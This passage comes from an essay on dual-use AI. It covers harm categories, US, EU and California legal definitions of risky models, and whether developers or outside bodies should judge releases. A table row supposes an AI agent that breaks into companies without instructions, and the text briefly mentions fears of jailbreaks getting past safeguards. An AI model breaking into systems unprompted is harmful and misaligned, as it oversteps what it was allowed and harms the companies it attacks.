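| A kitchen knife used in a stabbing | No | Yes | Direct |
| A translation program used by a stalker | No | Yes | Direct |
| A language model used to write a program that designs poisons | Yes | Yes | Higher-order |
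| An agent that breaks into companies without instructions | Only if someone was negligent | No | Higher-order |

The last row is a problem for Hähnel's scheme because he also uses "higher-order" for unintended harm that comes from the technology itself, and in those cases no one has misused it.

The most useful threshold for a developer is the potential for large-scale harm, applied to one capability at a time and compared with what people can already do without the model. This fits Koplin's view that the amount of harm matters more than the mechanism. This threshold excludes the knife and the translation program, but includes the ability to write a poison-design program if that would make large-scale poisoning easier. Hähnel's questions about who might misuse a capability and who might suffer can then help the developer decide whom to vet and whom to warn.

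### What the law calls these models

Legislators need a threshold that a company can apply before a release. The term "dual-use foundation model" came from *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30. According to NTIA, the term covered models even if they had safeguards.

Without that clause, a model like Fable 5 might have stopped meeting the definition when Anthropic added safeguards, then met it again three days after launch, when the government came to fear a jailbreak. The clause also prevented a company from avoiding the definition by promising that its safeguards worked. But the definition covered only large models with a wide range of uses, so it excluded a small specialized model like Urbina's, even though that model could propose chemical weapons.

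President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His own order of June 2, 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), uses the term "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities. A developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize a mandatory license.

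The Congressional Research Service says the order treats these models as potential dual-use tools, although the phrase "dual use" does not appear in the order. The new category depends on a model's cyberattack and defense capabilities. It is narrower in that respect, because a model dangerous only in biology might not qualify.

Outsiders cannot check this. The government finished the framework's details in August but had not published them by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question, and described the arrangement as de facto licensing.

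Other governments use different terms. California and New York have passed laws on "frontier models", according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The European Union's AI Act refers to "general-purpose AI models" and places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". European export law still uses "dual use" in its older sense, for items with both civil and military uses.

| Rule | Term | Main test |
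|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Dual-use foundation model | Size, range of uses and dangerous capabilities |
| US order of 2026 | Covered frontier model | Classified tests of cyber capabilities |
| EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024 | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations |
| California law, as passed in 2025 | Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ computing operations in training |

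The amount of computing used to train a model is a convenient legal test because a company can count it before knowing what the model can do, but it is a poor measure of danger. The filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained took almost the same amount of computing, yet differed greatly in their knowledge of biological threats. Testing capabilities directly is better in principle, though someone has to choose the tests and judge the results.

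### Who should judge

At present that is mostly the developer, which is made up of many people. One team collects the data, others train and test the model, and executives decide when to sell it. In Rappert and Selgelid's collection, Miller compares this kind of organization to an army, in which gunners, pilots and infantry jointly fight a battle by each doing their own job. People who act jointly can also be jointly responsible for the result. Miller says that if five men each stab a sixth, each is fully responsible for the death, although no single wound was necessary or sufficient to cause it.

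He does not think this holds for everyone in a large project. For example, the many scientists who worked on the human genome may each have only a small share of responsibility for the outcome. In an AI company, someone who maintains a data center's cooling system contributes little to the decision to release a model, but executives who read the model's safety test results and approve the release cannot excuse themselves by saying that many people shared the decision.

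The bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones argued in Impact Ethics in May 2026 that people pay too much attention to what researchers intend. No single person oversees how others will use a technology, so he asks who is in a position to notice a risk and whether they are able and willing to act on it. In a company, a tester may find a dangerous capability but have no power to delay the release, while the chief executive has that power but also a strong financial reason not to use it.

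Grinbaum and Adomaitis want rules that divide responsibility among everyone from the developer to the final user. They compare developers to parents, who are not responsible forever for everything their children do. Limiting developers' responsibility in this way is fair for harms that nobody could have foreseen, but much less fair when the developer measured the dangerous capability before release, because no one involved later was in a better position to prevent the harm.

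#### The case for outside review

Developers also have a conflict of interest. Miller warns that a firm facing fierce competition may give too much weight to its profits, especially if it thinks a rival will be less scrupulous. Its scientists may share the bias, since their own careers depend on the firm. Miller adds that relying on scientists to regulate themselves would be naive, because thousands of them have worked on weapons of mass destruction.

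Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe a debate over whether scientists can regulate themselves. Selgelid warned in 2007 that relying on self-regulation may mean overestimating scientists' ability to assess security risks. David Resnik argued in 2010 that self-regulation can work if scientists take part in good faith. Good faith is harder to count on in a company that has to promote the product it is judging. An outside body could be more impartial, and it could see secret intelligence about who might misuse a model.

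Outside reviewers may know too little to decide whether a model should be released. The committees that reviewed the mousepox proposal raised nothing beyond routine precautions, and a reviewer with 30 days may miss what a developer's own staff would find in a year. This is a good reason to give reviewers more time, more staff and full access to the model, but a weaker reason to leave the decision to the company, since the company can share what it knows with reviewers.

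Another reply is that reviewers are too cautious. People will blame them for a disaster they allowed, but patients rarely find out about a cure that a reviewer delayed. Smithson's chapter in Rappert and Selgelid adds that people tend to give small probabilities too much weight when they make decisions. But he also finds that they underestimate events nobody has anticipated. A reviewer may therefore worry too much about a familiar threat, such as a terrorist with smallpox, and too little about a new one. Smithson recommends teams of people with different backgrounds who listen to those they disagree with, though he admits this is hard to achieve.

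Whether a model is released could depend on who decides. Suppose a developer receives a tenth of a release's benefit as profit and bears a hundredth of the harm. It gains from any release whose harm is less than ten times the benefit. Suppose a reviewer gets a tenth of the blame for any harm and a hundredth of the credit for any good. The reviewer does best by blocking every release whose benefit is less than ten times the harm. Both would judge the extreme cases correctly, but they would disagree whenever benefit and harm are within a factor of ten of each other. Each would then decide the close cases by self-interest, though these need the most careful thought.

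A government is not necessarily a neutral judge either. Miller points out that because countries compete, each may favor its own companies over the interests of humanity. The NSA has its own uses for a model good at cyberattack, and it now uses secret tests to decide which models the 2026 order covers. The Congressional Research Service notes that the voluntary scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

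It would be better for the developer to supply the evidence and for an independent body, with no stake in the sales or the weapons, to decide whether to restrict the few capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Such a body would tend to be cautious, so it should have to publish an estimate of both the harm and the good that each refusal prevents. If it restricts a model's help with viruses, for example, it should ask virologists what work they had to abandon.
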